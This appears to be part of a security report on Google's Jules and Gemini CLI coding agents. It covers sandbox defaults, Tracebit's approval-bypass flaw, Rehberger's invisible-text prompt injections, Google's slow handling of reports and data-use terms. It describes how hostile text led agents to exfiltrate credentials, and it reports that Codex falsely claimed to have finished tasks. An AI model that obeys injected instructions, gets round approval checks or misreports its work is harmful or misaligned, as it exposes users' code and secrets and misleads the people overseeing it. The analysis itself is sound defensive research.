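The article also has evidence on approval prompts that Google's pages lack. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of prompts and paid less attention as the number grew. Most requests are presumably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, but it does suggest that users could easily approve a harmful one. Anthropic then added a sandbox, which reduced the number of prompts by 84%. Google, by contrast, keeps the sandbox off for the people who answer prompts.

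On a Mac, Google's and Anthropic's sandboxes both use Seatbelt, and by default both let the agent read widely but write only in or near the project. The main difference is that Anthropic blocks the network by default and Google allows it. Anthropic's experience suggests that the network restriction is the more important part of the sandbox. In an internal exercise, an employee pasted in a prompt that a colleague had written to deceive them, and Claude sent login credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the network and on readable files would have stopped this, because the request seemed to come from the user. Gemini CLI's default profile has neither limit.

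Anthropic also disclosed that three of the flaws outsiders reported in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026 involved code that ran before the user had agreed to trust a folder. It advised other developers not to read a project's settings until the user has agreed. Gemini CLI departs from that advice because it scans the settings before the trust dialog so that it can warn the user about them. Reading a file is much safer than acting on it, so the scan doesn't prove there is a flaw, but it does make it more important that the code reading the settings is correct.

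In other respects, the products differ less than the articles suggest. Claude Code's users also have to turn on its sandbox, according to Anthropic's help pages. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code shows a warning and continues without it, unless the user has chosen to make this an error. Anthropic documents this case, but Google's guide does not cover what happens when a user without Docker starts Gemini CLI on Linux with --yolo, the only mode that is supposed to turn on the sandbox automatically.

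Willison (2026), in *How we contain Claude across products*, a blog post praising Anthropic's article, complained that sandboxing products "are rarely thoroughly documented", which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. He did not discuss Gemini CLI, but the complaint partly applies to it. Google's guide is clear about which sandboxing methods exist and how to turn them on. It is much less clear about what the agent can still access under each one, particularly which folders enter a container, how the Windows sandbox works and when the network is open. A determined reader can look these things up in the public code, but Agent Safehouse did so and still missed the approval prompts.

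## The Tracebit report and Google's response, June to July 2025

Google released Gemini CLI on 25 June 2025. Two days later, the security company Tracebit reported a command-execution flaw to Google's Vulnerability Disclosure Program (VDP). An attacker could trick the approval safeguard so that Gemini CLI ran commands without the user's knowledge. The flaw affected the default settings, so users were vulnerable even if they had not used --yolo or declared the code trusted.

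Tracebit thought the likely victims were developers reviewing an unfamiliar open-source library or a job applicant's code. People often use an agent in that situation because they have not read the project themselves. In Tracebit's demonstration, login credentials left the researcher's machine while the screen showed an ordinary conversation about the code. Tracebit sells decoy credentials that raise an alarm when an intruder uses them, so it benefits from worry about such attacks. But Google accepted the report and changed the program, so there is little doubt that the flaw was real.

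It is less certain how easily an attacker could have used the flaw. TechRadar's *Google Gemini security flaw could have let anyone access systems* described the attack as "not that easy to pull off" because it took some preparation and depended on what the user had already approved. Tracebit acknowledged that the attack was likely but not certain to succeed, though it had found it quite reliable in its own trials.

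### The two ratings

Google rated the report the day it arrived, at P2 for priority (how soon staff should deal with a problem) and S4 for severity (how bad the problem is). Google describes five priority levels in its guide to Issue Tracker, its bug-tracking system, and adds that teams generally set their own criteria.

| Priority | Google's description, in brief |
|---|---|
| P0 | Needs attention immediately, with whatever resources it takes |
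| P1 | Needs attention quickly, because it significantly affects a large share of users and any workaround is partial or painful |
| P2 | Needs attention on a reasonable timescale (the default level) |
| P3 | Staff should deal with it when they can |
| P4 | Staff should deal with it eventually |

The guide does not define the severity levels. An unattributed remark quoted on GitHub describes S0 as the most urgent, S2 as standard and S4 as the least urgent. The remark is weak evidence, but it matches the numbering of the priority scale. If it is right, Google first gave its lowest severity rating to a flaw that let strangers run commands on a developer's computer, and set it to be handled at the ordinary pace.

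The P2 rating may not reflect much thought, since P2 is the default. Google's guide also assigns P2 to problems that would rank higher if they had no reasonable workaround, and whoever rated the report may have counted the sandbox as a workaround. Neither Google nor Tracebit has explained the rating.

On 23 July, 26 days after the report, Google raised the flaw's priority by one level to P1 and its severity by three levels to S1, and escalated it to the product team. *Tracebit finds major vulnerability in Google Gemini CLI tool* (Williams, 2025) called this "the highest priority and most severe status", but P0 ranks above P1 on Google's published scale, and S0 apparently ranks above S1. The difference may matter little in practice, because Google describes P0 in terms of outages and critical functions that nobody can use, which hardly fits a security flaw in a program that otherwise works.

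It is unclear why Google changed its mind. Williams wrote that the risk had become clearer, but Tracebit's timeline gives no reason. CyberScoop's *Researchers flag flaw in Google's AI coding assistant* also describes a lower first rating and a later escalation without explaining the change. Google may have reconsidered because other people had started to notice the problem. Tracebit wrote that several people had independently found at least the faulty check on commands in the month after launch, and linked to three examples.

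### The fix

Google released the fix in version 0.1.14 on Friday 25 July, 28 days after the report and two days after the escalation. Tracebit published its findings on Monday 28 July, the date it had agreed with Google, so users had a weekend to update first.

The report therefore had a low rating for most of the 28 days. The engineers may have started work before the escalation, so the repair could have taken longer than two days, but a more accurate first rating would probably have protected users sooner. Anyone who had used the program with its default settings since launch had been exposed for 30 days.

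After the update, Gemini CLI showed the full command and asked the user to approve each additional program that the command would start. According to SC Media's *Google fixes Gemini CLI flaws that risked silent data exfiltration*, Tracebit confirmed that the new version asks about every command in a request. On Tracebit's account, it asks about whatever the user has not already approved, and the user still has to spot the danger. ITPro's *A flaw in Google's new Gemini CLI tool* describes the new version as requiring approval for "anything suspicious", which could suggest that the program now recognises dangerous commands.

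The update fixed the approval safeguard but did not prevent prompt injection. A hidden instruction could still lead the model to propose a harmful command, which the user could now refuse.

Tracebit also examined OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude, and neither appeared vulnerable. It credited their stricter handling of commands and allow lists, and found their models more resistant to malicious instructions. It published no figures, so its comparison of the models is only an impression. Its comparison of the command checks is more informative, because it suggests that Google's competitors had already solved that part of the problem when Gemini CLI came out.

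### Google's statement

Google's VDP team read an early draft of Tracebit's post and sent a comment on 25 July, the day of the fix. The team wrote that Gemini CLI's security model was "centered on providing robust, multi-layered sandboxing". It listed integrations with Docker, Podman and macOS Seatbelt, and added that Google supplied "pre-built containers that Gemini CLI can use automatically for seamless protection". It said anyone who "chooses not to use sandboxing" would see "a persistent warning in red text throughout their session".

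Google's defence was that a sandbox was available and that the program warned people who did not use one. The team did not comment on the flaw or its rating, or mention approval prompts, the safeguard that had failed. A month earlier, Google's newsletter had cited human oversight as the safeguard.

SC Media, ITPro and Williams all printed the statement in full, but only SC Media paired it with Tracebit's observation that "no sandbox" was the default. Williams instead referred to warnings for users "opting out of sandboxing", which repeats Google's suggestion that those users had chosen to run without a sandbox.

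#### Did users choose to go without a sandbox?

Most people who ran Gemini CLI without a sandbox probably had not chosen to, because the sandbox was off by default.

Tracebit confirmed the claim about the warning, reporting that red text at the bottom of the screen had shown "no sandbox" during its own tests. But the notice could help only people who knew what a sandbox was and why they might need one. It also appeared in every unprotected session, whether the project was safe or hostile, so it could not alert users to a command running out of sight, and people tend to stop noticing a warning that never changes.

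#### Was the sandbox ready to use?

Google's early sandbox guide makes the "pre-built containers" sound less convenient than the statement did. The container method "requires building the sandbox image locally" or using one published by the user's organisation. (An image is the template from which a container starts.) A longer, undated copy of the guide has the same requirement. Google may have been supplying ready-made images by July without having updated the guide, but a user who followed the guide would still have expected some setup beyond installing Docker or Podman. Seatbelt, which Mac users already had, was much closer to the "seamless protection" that Google described.

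#### Would it have stopped the attack?

On a Mac, the default sandbox profile allowed network access, so a hidden command could still have sent a developer's credentials to an attacker, although it could not have deleted files elsewhere on the disk.

A container would have given better protection, but Tracebit's demonstration extracted the user's environment variables, and neither copy of the guide explains which of these enter the container.

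Tracebit agreed with Google that sandboxes were worth having and advised people to use them wherever possible. But Google's argument was weak because it presented an optional, partial protection as central to the product's security, when most users were relying on approval prompts.

The statement also fits badly with the second rating, S1. If the prompts were only a convenience and the sandbox was the real barrier, a way around the prompts would be a minor bug and S4 would be defensible. By raising the rating to S1 and repairing the check, Google treated the prompts as a security barrier. That was the better position for users, but Google did not state this position publicly, so users could not tell from its comment how much protection it expected the prompts to provide.

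### What Google itself published

Google published very little about the flaw. The release notes for version 0.1.14 list more than a hundred changes, mostly by the short titles programmers gave them, and none mentions Tracebit, a vulnerability or a reason to update urgently. The entry most likely to refer to the fix is titled "Safer Shell command Execution", from which few readers would have guessed that earlier versions could leak their passwords. It appears among items about colour themes and support for code editors.

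The flaw Tracebit reported received no CVE number or CVSS score, according to BeyondMachines' *Gemini CLI vulnerability enables silent code execution via prompt injection*. In May 2026, GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Google/Gemini-Cli package* listed the April 2026 flaw but not Tracebit's. Google is unlikely to have posted a notice that GitLab's database missed, since such databases draw on GitHub's public advisories.

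Many companies use software that checks the programs on their computers against lists of known flaws. Without an advisory, the flaw had no entry on those lists, so that software would not have flagged a laptop still running version 0.1.13. Gemini CLI had its own update notice, but users would not have learned from it that this update fixed a serious flaw.

Google does not appear to have changed its help pages in response either. The longer copy of the sandbox guide has the same defaults as the first version and does not mention the flaw. It mainly adds a section on passing extra options to Docker or Podman, which gives "disabling security features for specific use cases" as an example.

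Google was more candid in *Shell Tool (run_shell_command)*, its page on the tool that runs terminal commands. It warned there that a setting for blocking particular commands "can be easily bypassed" and is "not a security mechanism", and recommended listing the permitted commands instead. This was useful advice, but the page does not mention the approvals that users give during a session, which were at issue in Tracebit's report. The surviving copy is undated, so it may describe the program before or after the fix.

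Tracebit did not report any real victims, but it found that Gemini CLI's logs seemed to keep only what the user had typed, not the agent's replies or actions. Users therefore had little evidence for checking whether they had been attacked, and the absence of known attacks is weak evidence that none took place. The release notes for 0.1.14 list a new option to log entire exchanges with the model, which could help with later investigations but could not recover earlier sessions.

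CyberScoop noted that 404 Media had reported the previous week on a hacker who compromised Amazon's coding assistant by similar means and added commands telling it to wipe users' computers.

### Speed and openness

Google's policies for its other open-source projects suggest what someone reporting a flaw could expect. In one, Google promises to respond within five working days and says that it coordinates disclosure on GitHub, including through a security advisory. Bazel's *Security Policy*, which covers a Google tool for building software, offers to process a report within a day and respond within a week, depending on severity, but promises an advisory only "when necessary". These policies do not formally cover Gemini CLI, but they use the same reporting address, and an early Gemini CLI README also pointed to Google's reporting process and to advisories on GitHub.

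Google met the promises about speed by rating Tracebit's report on the day it arrived. Neither policy sets a deadline for a fix. Google's fix took 28 days, well within the 90 days that Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows vendors before it publishes. But 90 days is an outer limit, and this flaw was comparatively easy to find. If several people came across part of it within a month, an attacker could have done so too, and 26 days is a long time for such a report to stay in the lowest severity class.

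Google also agreed a publication date with Tracebit, reviewed the draft and provided a comment. Tracebit's post contains no complaint about how Google treated the company. Nearly everything publicly known about the case comes from that post, including both ratings and Google's defence.

Google was less open with its users. Under the stricter of the two policies, it should have published an advisory. Bazel's policy allows more discretion, but an advisory still seems necessary for a flaw that Google itself rated S1. Google did later publish an advisory for Gemini CLI, in April 2026, when it changed the rules on workspace trust and allow lists. That advisory is listed in OSV, a public database of software flaws.

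## Jules at general availability, August 2025

Google took Jules out of beta on 6 August 2025, two weeks after raising Tracebit's report on Gemini CLI to severity S1. The announcement, *Jules, our asynchronous coding agent, is now available for everyone*, was a short post about features and prices. Google reported that thousands of developers had given Jules tens of thousands of tasks during the beta and had publicly shared more than 140,000 code improvements. Google also mentioned hundreds of bug fixes, a tidier interface and the ability to reuse an earlier setup.

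The post did not discuss security, privacy or risk. In May, Korevec had called the virtual machine secure and promised that Jules did not train on private code. Google presumably still stood by those assurances, since the press repeated the one about training later in August. Leaving beta usually means a company considers a product ready for ordinary work, so many new users would have read this post and not the one from May.

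### Plans and limits

Google described its paid plans as having "5x" and "20x" higher limits. The ITPro article *Google's new Jules coding agent is free to use for anyone* gave the actual numbers.

| Plan | Monthly price | Tasks per day | Tasks at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | Free | 15 | 3 |
| Google AI Pro | $19.99 | 100 | 15 |
| Google AI Ultra | $249.99 | 300 | 60 |

Free users got less than they had in the beta, which at the end of May allowed everyone 60 tasks a day and five at once. The limit on concurrent tasks, in the last column, matters most for safety. A person who runs three tasks at once can read three plans and follow three activity feeds. Few people can do that for 60, so a subscriber who used the Ultra plan fully would have had to rely on automatic plan approval and a quick look at the results.

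ITPro described human approval as a "safety precaution" because Jules makes no permanent change to a project until a person agrees. That is true of the project's main version, but approval at the end cannot retrieve data that has already left Jules's machine.

Google also released several features within days of the announcement, including one that gave users more control. In Interactive Plan mode, added on 8 August, Jules reads the code and asks clarifying questions before it settles on a plan. Users have to choose this mode from a menu when they start a task, and it mainly guards against misunderstandings.

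### What the critic checks

The critic, also released on 8 August, is a second AI reviewer that examines Jules's code before the user sees it. In its changelog, Google wrote that it had built the critic to make every line of code "robust, secure, and efficient". Korevec, Hassen and Zhang (2025), in *Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally*, explained four days later how it worked:

1. The user gives Jules a task, and Jules writes a patch (a set of proposed changes).
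2. The critic reads the whole patch and its description once and makes an overall judgement.
3. If the critic finds a problem, it describes the problem to Jules, which revises the patch. The critic does not edit the code itself.
4. The critic can then read the new version, and the exchange continues until it has no more objections.

Google gave three examples of what the critic might flag: a patch that passes every test but contains a logic error that would show up with other inputs, one that silently drops a required piece of information, and one that works but is needlessly slow. All three are unintentional errors that ordinary tests and linters (programs that check code against fixed rules) often miss.

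The post mentions security only as an aim, in the phrase "fewer slop PRs, better test coverage, stronger security". This most likely means that Jules should write code with fewer weaknesses, which would be useful, since research by the security company Veracode, cited by ITPro, found vulnerabilities in almost half of the code that leading models generated. But Google did not present the critic as a defence against attack. It used "adversarial review" to mean one AI challenging the work of another, and neither the changelog nor the post mentions prompt injection or hostile text.

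The critic's design also makes it a poor defence. It reads the finished patch, which, like the diff, would not show that a command had sent a password to an outside server. The critic might notice a backdoor, a hidden way into a program that an attacker could use later, because the extra code would be in the patch. But it compares the patch with a description that Jules presumably wrote, and a manipulated Jules might describe the backdoor as part of the task. Korevec and colleagues hoped that later versions of the critic would use tools and step in at more points during a task.

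From 15 August, users could publish unfinished work to GitHub at any point in a task. The critic reviewed changes before completion, so it had presumably not reviewed work that users published early.

Google published no test results for the critic, so it is hard to say how many mistakes it caught or how often it raised false alarms. Google's *Improved Jules Critic* (2025) describes a 3 September update that let the critic take more of the surrounding context into account and let users watch its analysis as it worked. Google again described the critic's purpose as finding "potential bugs and logic flaws". Korevec and colleagues had told users to always review the generated code carefully.

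### No safety report on Jules

Google does not appear to have published a model card, a system card or any safety test results for Jules as a product. Neither the Jules announcement nor its changelog for the summer of 2025 mentions any. In November 2026, the index in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* covered dozens of models, including ones for music and robots, but had no entry for Jules or Gemini CLI. It did list Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a model that operates a browser. Staufer and colleagues counted that model's card as specific to an agent, so Google was willing to publish a card for at least one agent.

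Google last updated the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model inside Jules, on 27 June 2025. That was nearly six weeks before Jules left beta, so the card cannot have covered the critic or web search. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 9 May, shows the safety information such a card contains. It reports how often the model broke rules about harmful content, such as hate speech and dangerous advice, compared with an earlier model, and names refusing too readily and a "preachy" tone as the main safety limitations. Its sections on intended use, limitations and content safety do not mention Jules.

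The preview card also reports that the May version of the model solved 5 of 8 easy, 13 of 28 medium and 4 of 12 hard challenges in one set of cybersecurity tests. An earlier version had crossed one of Google's early-warning thresholds for cybersecurity, and Google responded by planning more frequent tests. These results help to judge whether a criminal could use the model to attack other people, but not whether a stranger could turn Jules against its own user.

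Google's other documents on its models contain equally little about Jules. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report from June, presents work across whole repositories as one of the model's strengths, but only in general terms. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from November, lists the products through which Google distributes its models, including Antigravity but not Jules or Gemini CLI.

### OpenAI's card for Codex

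OpenAI released a very similar product, its hosted Codex agent, in the same month that Jules entered public beta. Like Jules, Codex worked on a copy of a repository in the cloud and proposed its changes as a pull request. Willison (2025), in *6th August 2025*, called Jules "Google's version" of Codex. OpenAI's eight-page *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) is dated 16 May, three days before the Jules beta opened. It names four risks specific to Codex: users might ask for harmful software, a prompt injection might succeed, the agent might make mistakes, and it might falsely claim to have finished a task.

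OpenAI then reported the following tests of codex-1, the version of its o3 model that ran the agent. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| What OpenAI tested | Score |
|---|---|
| Avoiding unsafe answers in 13 categories of forbidden content | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts that try to talk a model out of refusing | 0.98 |
| Refusing to write malicious software (two sets of test cases) | 0.97 and 0.98 |
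| Admitting that it could not complete a task | 0.15 before special training, 0.85 after |
| Ignoring prompt injections during coding tasks | 0.98 |

The fourth row is the most unusual because OpenAI disclosed an unflattering result. Early versions of its agent often claimed to have done impossible tasks, such as editing code that did not exist. Even after the extra training, the agent failed to admit the problem in about one in seven test cases. Google warned Jules users to check the agent's work but published nothing that would let them judge how often Jules made such claims.

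The prompt injection score of 0.98 needs more caution, since it means that about one attack in fifty succeeded. OpenAI did not report how many attacks it tried or whether the attackers could adapt after a failure, and its examples were fairly mild, such as telling the agent to stop work or print a particular word. The card is more convincing on the limits around the model. At launch, Codex had internet access only while it copied the project and installed packages, before the agent took control, so an agent compromised by an injection had no connection through which to send out the user's code.

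That protection had become optional by the time Willison tried Codex in June. According to Willison, Rehberger then showed that OpenAI's suggested list of permitted sites was too broad to keep an attacker out. OpenAI's handling of his report was not a good example for Google. Rehberger reported the problem on 10 June, and OpenAI closed the report as "Not Applicable" the same day, according to *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red.

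OpenAI kept publishing cards as Codex changed. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), published on 15 September, covered a new Codex model that also ran in a terminal. A card for GPT-5.2-Codex followed in December and covered safeguards in both the model and the product. Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for only three agents in their survey, including Codex. They did not assess Jules, possibly because they excluded tools that could only write code.

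### Rehberger's three reports

Rehberger published his findings on Jules on 13, 14 and 15 August, within ten days of its leaving beta. Each report concerned a different safeguard:

- **13 August:** Nothing reliably stopped Jules from sending private data to outside sites after it had read hostile text.
- **14 August:** An outsider could take remote control of Jules's machine, because Google had not restricted its outgoing internet connections.
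- **15 August:** Instructions that a person could not see on the screen could steer Jules, and the check on its plan did not stop them because the plan was approved automatically.

Willison quoted the phrase "unrestricted outbound Internet connectivity" in his summary of the 14 August report. Google discloses this internet access in its FAQ for Jules. Rehberger added a demonstration of what the access made possible once someone had manipulated the agent.

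According to the third report, Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, the Gemini models themselves can read certain characters that screens do not display, and often obey instructions written in them. A user could therefore inspect a GitHub issue containing such instructions, see nothing wrong and hand it to Jules. Starting a task by labelling an issue made this easier, because Jules copied in the issue's full text, including the hidden part.

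Rehberger used his own test repository and harmless additions, and he reported no victims. He noted that the models did not always follow hidden text, although he expected the success rate to rise. A successful attack would have been confined to Jules's temporary machine, but it could still have seriously harmed a company whose main asset is its source code.

Rehberger observed that the hidden instructions did not appear in the text of the task, but they added steps to Jules's plan that nobody had requested. A person who read the plan closely could have caught the attack, but in his first demonstration no one had to approve the plan before Jules went ahead. He advised users to read the plan and the final code carefully, and to avoid giving Jules issues from people they did not trust.

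Embrace The Red advised users, "for now at least", not to let Jules work on private or important source code. Google's documentation did not go that far; its FAQ told users only to keep secrets such as passwords out of the repository. The difference matters because Google was selling Jules to companies, whose code is usually private.

### Google's handling of the reports

Rehberger's post gives this record for the hidden-text weakness:

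- **22 February 2024:** Rehberger reports the weakness in the Gemini models. Google accepts it as a valid bug and passes it to the product team.
- **Early 2025:** Google releases Gemini 2.5, which follows hidden instructions far more often than its predecessors did.
- **26 May 2025:** Rehberger reports that the weakness affects Jules, one week after the public beta opened.
- **6 August 2025:** Google takes Jules out of beta, 72 days after that report.
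- **Early August 2025:** Rehberger sends Google drafts of his posts, as Google had asked.
- **15 August 2025:** He repeats the attack successfully and publishes. He sees no mitigation and has heard nothing about the status of his report.

Google released Jules to the general public with the hidden-text weakness in place, almost 18 months after the original report, which it had accepted as valid. It had repaired the flaw that Tracebit found in Gemini CLI within 28 days. That flaw lay in a check that one team could rewrite, while the hidden-text weakness affected every product built on Gemini. The account of the hidden-text weakness comes from Rehberger alone, and Google's reasons are unknown.

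No later fix or public reply is evident. Rehberger promised to update his post if he learned more, and it contains no update. In Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up*, his list of the August series, two reports on the coding agent Amp have "Fixed" in their titles and the three on Jules do not, which is weak evidence that the Jules problems remained unfixed. His November post, *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, is clearer evidence. In it, he wrote that Google had still not addressed the weakness in its models or their API. He found Gemini 3 "exceptional" at reading invisible instructions, so better models had made the problem worse.

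Google's Jules documents changed little, and the August changelog has no security entry. The FAQ's advice to review files other than code could be a response to Rehberger, but the page is undated, and the advice would not help against text that a reviewer cannot see. In January 2026, Google added an agent that reviews automatically approved plans. This came closer to addressing Rehberger's attack, because a careful reader could have caught it at that stage.

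Google included Jules in a bug bounty for its AI products. SecurityWeek reported that the programme put Jules in its "standard" tier, with up to $15,000 for an attack that extracts sensitive data. However, a bounty does not commit Google to fixing a weakness, and existing users do not learn about known weaknesses through it.

### Would a fix have crippled Jules?

Willison noticed that many of the companies in Rehberger's series had not fixed flaws after 90 or 120 days. He thought that in most of these cases a fix would have made the tool much less useful, and concluded that some of the products were "simply insecure as designed". He was writing about the whole series, on the day of the third Jules report. Rehberger had told Google about hidden text in Jules only 81 days earlier, so the usual time for fixing that flaw had not yet passed.

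His explanation fits the open internet connection quite well. Jules needs to download packages, and Google had just added web search as a selling point, so many tasks would have failed if Google had cut the connection completely. His explanation also fits prompt injection in general, for which nobody has a complete remedy. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, wrote on behalf of Google's AI security team that prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". He was discussing Google's office software, but the same difficulty applies to a coding agent.

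Google had options between giving Jules unrestricted internet access and giving it none. It could have let users decide whether the agent worked online, as OpenAI did with Codex, or limited the agent to a list of permitted sites, though Rehberger's work on Codex shows that a carelessly chosen list gives little protection.

Willison's explanation is much less convincing for hidden text. Programmers have little use for invisible characters, and Google could have removed them from issues and web pages before the model read them, or at least shown users that they were there. Amp fixed the same weakness in its agent, and nothing in Rehberger's series suggests that the fix made the agent less useful. Google may have wanted to fix the problem in its models rather than in each product. That would explain a delay, but not why Jules users had no protection in the meantime.

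Google could also have warned users about the hidden-text weakness in Jules without changing the product. It had known about the weakness since May, but its public documents for Jules in August contained no list of known issues. Embrace The Red recorded that Google published such a list for Antigravity in November 2025, when researchers began reporting flaws about a week after its release, and said it was working on fixes.

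## Data-use terms for both agents

When Jules left beta in August 2025, Google rewrote the privacy notice in the agent's data-use terms but did not warn users about the hidden-text weakness. A company with unreleased software needs to know whether Google may train on its code, because a model sometimes repeats parts of its training data to other people. It also needs to know who may read the code and how long Google keeps copies.

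For Jules, Google's rule on training with users' data depended on whether the repository was private. For Gemini CLI, it depended on how the user signed in, and private code got no special treatment. Under default settings, Google could therefore train on a private file used with the free version of Gemini CLI, but not on the same file used with the free version of Jules.

### Jules and private repositories

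When the public beta opened in May 2025, Korevec promised that Jules did not train on private code, but her promise did not cover public code. HotHardware's *Google Jules Autonomous Coding Agent Exits Beta With New Pricing And Features* reported that some users found the privacy policy confusing, and that Google then assured them it would train only on public repositories. *Jules Exits Beta*, a blog post about the August release by the developer Nyambura, reported that the revised notice explicitly ruled out training generative AI models on content submitted from private repositories.

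The revision probably changed the wording more than the practice, since Google had excluded private code from the start. Its main benefit was clarifying the position on public code. Anyone can already copy a public repository, so its owner loses little if Google trains on the published files. But a user's instructions to Jules and the unfinished code on its virtual machine are not public, and the term "public repositories" leaves it unclear whether Google may train on them too.

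TechCrunch reported Korevec's shorter version of the rule, that no data was sent if a repository was private. This cannot be literally true, since Jules works on a copy of the repository in Google Cloud, according to Techzine's *Google launches AI coding agent Jules*. Korevec presumably meant that Google sent no private data for training, but someone who read only TechCrunch's version could have concluded that private code never reached Google.

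Google was more careful in the Jules FAQ, where it wrote that "we do not use your private repositories to train models". This is slightly broader than the notice as Nyambura describes it, because it is not limited to generative models. But it covers only training, and only the contents of the repository. Google's answer leaves several other matters open:

- **Prompts:** A task description typed into Jules is not clearly part of the repository, even when it describes private code in detail.
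- **Logs:** Jules's activity feed records the output of commands, which may include private code. The FAQ does not cover these records.
- **Feedback:** Google says that feedback goes "straight to the team", so a user who pastes code into a bug report should expect Google's staff to read it.
- **Retention:** The FAQ gives no period after which Google deletes prompts or logs. From 3 July 2025 users could delete tasks, but Google did not explain in the changelog whether this also removed its own copies.
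- **Human review:** The FAQ does not address whether Google's employees or contractors may read private code for purposes other than training.

The FAQ answer ends with a link about how Google uses data "to improve Jules", which suggests that Google did use some of it. Engineers might, for example, study failed tasks to find bugs without training a model on them. In a discussion of Gemini CLI that ipsum2 started on the forum Hacker News, a commenter argued that a promise not to train is useless without a policy for deleting the data. The promise still has some value, because training can spread code in ways that storage does not. But stored code can leak, and a company can later change its policy on the code it has kept.

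Paying for Jules did not change the privacy promise. Nyambura also reported that in August 2025 only individual accounts ending in @gmail.com could buy the paid plans, while businesses could fill in a form to express interest. Business customers of Gemini CLI already had separate terms.

### Gemini CLI's terms by sign-in method

Google publishes Gemini CLI under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone read and reuse the code. The licence does not cover the prompts and project files that the program sends to Google's models. Google handles that data under the terms of whichever service receives it, which depends on how the user signs in.

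#### Personal Google accounts

In *Gemini CLI の無料利用でも Google の ML モデルの改善に使用されなくする*, a guide to opting out of training, the Japanese developer 大栗 (2025) thought that most people used the free Google login. Those users received Gemini Code Assist for individuals, which was subject to Google's general terms of service and a separate privacy notice.

According to the notice, which 大栗 reproduced, Google collected prompts, related code, the model's output, code edits, usage information and feedback to improve its products and machine-learning technologies. Human reviewers could read and annotate this material after Google disconnected it from the user's account. Google kept the disconnected copies for up to 18 months.

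Removing the account name protects the user's identity much better than it protects the code. A file may name a company in its first line, and anyone who reads a password in the file can use it. Google also asked users not to submit confidential information. That is reasonable advice for a chatbot, where people choose what to paste, but harder to follow with an agent that chooses which files to read.

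Users could not opt out inside the program at launch, but Google added a way to do so three days later, in version 0.1.6 on 28 June 2025. A user could type `/privacy`, read the notice and answer "No" when asked whether Google could use the data to develop and improve its products. 大栗 added that people had to opt out separately in each environment, so someone who had refused in a code editor had to refuse again in the terminal.

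Reviewers read the data to improve products, so answering "No" presumably stopped the review as well as the training. The notice does not explain what happened to data already collected. Google may have been unable to find a user's copies after disconnecting them from the account.

Subscribers to Google's AI Pro and Ultra plans had less clear terms. In the Hacker News discussion, one person asked whether a plan costing $250 a month counted as personal and whether Google trained on the code, and nobody from Google answered. The 2026 terms page refers these subscribers to Google's general terms, extra terms for Google One subscriptions and the general privacy policy, but contains no direct statement about training. Another commenter concluded from Google's explanations that it did not train on anything users paid for, but the terms page does not support this for Pro and Ultra.

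#### Unpaid and paid API keys

A developer could instead sign in with a Gemini API key. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in effect since 23 March 2026, distinguish unpaid from paid use.

For unpaid use, Google may train on prompts and answers, and human reviewers may read them. As with personal accounts, Google first disconnects the material from the user and asks people not to submit anything sensitive, but these terms do not give the 18-month limit. Users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom are an exception, because Google treats their data like that of paying customers even when they use the service for free. The notice for personal accounts, as 大栗 reproduced it, had no such exception. Going by the wording of these documents, a developer in Berlin was better protected with a free API key than with the free Google login.

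For paid use, Google does not use prompts or answers to improve its products. It still logs them "for a limited period of time", which the terms do not define, to detect prohibited use and meet legal requirements. Google also stores prompts, context and output for 30 days when a request uses Grounding with Google Search, which lets the model base its answers on search results. The 30-day storage probably applies when Gemini CLI searches the web with a paid key.

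Google also changed what counts as paid use. Under the 2025 wording of the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, available in a third-party copy, all of a developer's use counted as paid once they had activated a billing account, even use of the free quota. Under the March 2026 wording, API use is paid only if the request goes through a cloud project with active billing. A developer who pays for one project but takes a Gemini CLI key from another without billing could reasonably have expected the paid protections under the older wording. Under the newer wording, Google may train on code sent with that key unless the regional exception applies.

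The 2026 terms also make users "solely responsible" for what agentic services do and forbid them from automatically bypassing requests for human confirmation. The ban seems to conflict with Gemini CLI's `--yolo` option. It may apply only to requests from Google's service, such as those from the Computer Use API, the clause's only example. Google does not clarify this.

#### Standard and Enterprise licences

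Gemini Code Assist Standard and Enterprise are paid licences for organisations, covered by Google's cloud terms. On the 2025 terms page, Google promised to treat inputs as confidential, not to collect prompts, answers or code, and not to train on them. In its FAQ, Google Cloud words the training promise more cautiously, ruling out training only "without your permission". According to the FAQ, customers who opt in to some features of the Trusted Tester Program share data for product improvement, but not for training.

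"Not collected" also needs a qualification for organisations that use code customization, which adapts suggestions to their own code. According to Google's *Gemini Code Assist Standard 和 Enterprise 如何使用您的数据*, the Chinese edition of a page about these licences, the feature stores the organisation's private code. This storage is necessary for the feature, so it does not contradict the promise about training, but a company that wants Google to keep no copy of its code would need to leave the feature off.

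Organisations can also connect Gemini CLI to Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for building with AI models. Google made the same promises about collection and training for Vertex AI on its 2025 terms page. 大栗 recommended Vertex AI or one of the two licences for confidential work.

### Usage statistics

Gemini CLI also collects usage statistics by default, according to Google's 2025 settings page. On the current page, Google says the statistics cover which tools the agent used, whether they succeeded, how long requests took, and settings such as the approval mode. Google also says they are anonymized and exclude prompts, answers, file contents and personal details. Users can turn them off by setting `usageStatisticsEnabled` to `false` in the settings file.

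Google gave a different account in its 2025 terms page, calling this setting the "single control for all optional data collection" and saying that it also covered prompts and answers for personal accounts and unpaid API keys. Users in the Hacker News discussion noticed the contradiction during the launch period. A member of the Gemini CLI team, posting as fhinkel, confirmed that the statistics included prompts and answers, and added, "I have no idea why legal insists we write 'statistics' rather than 'data'."

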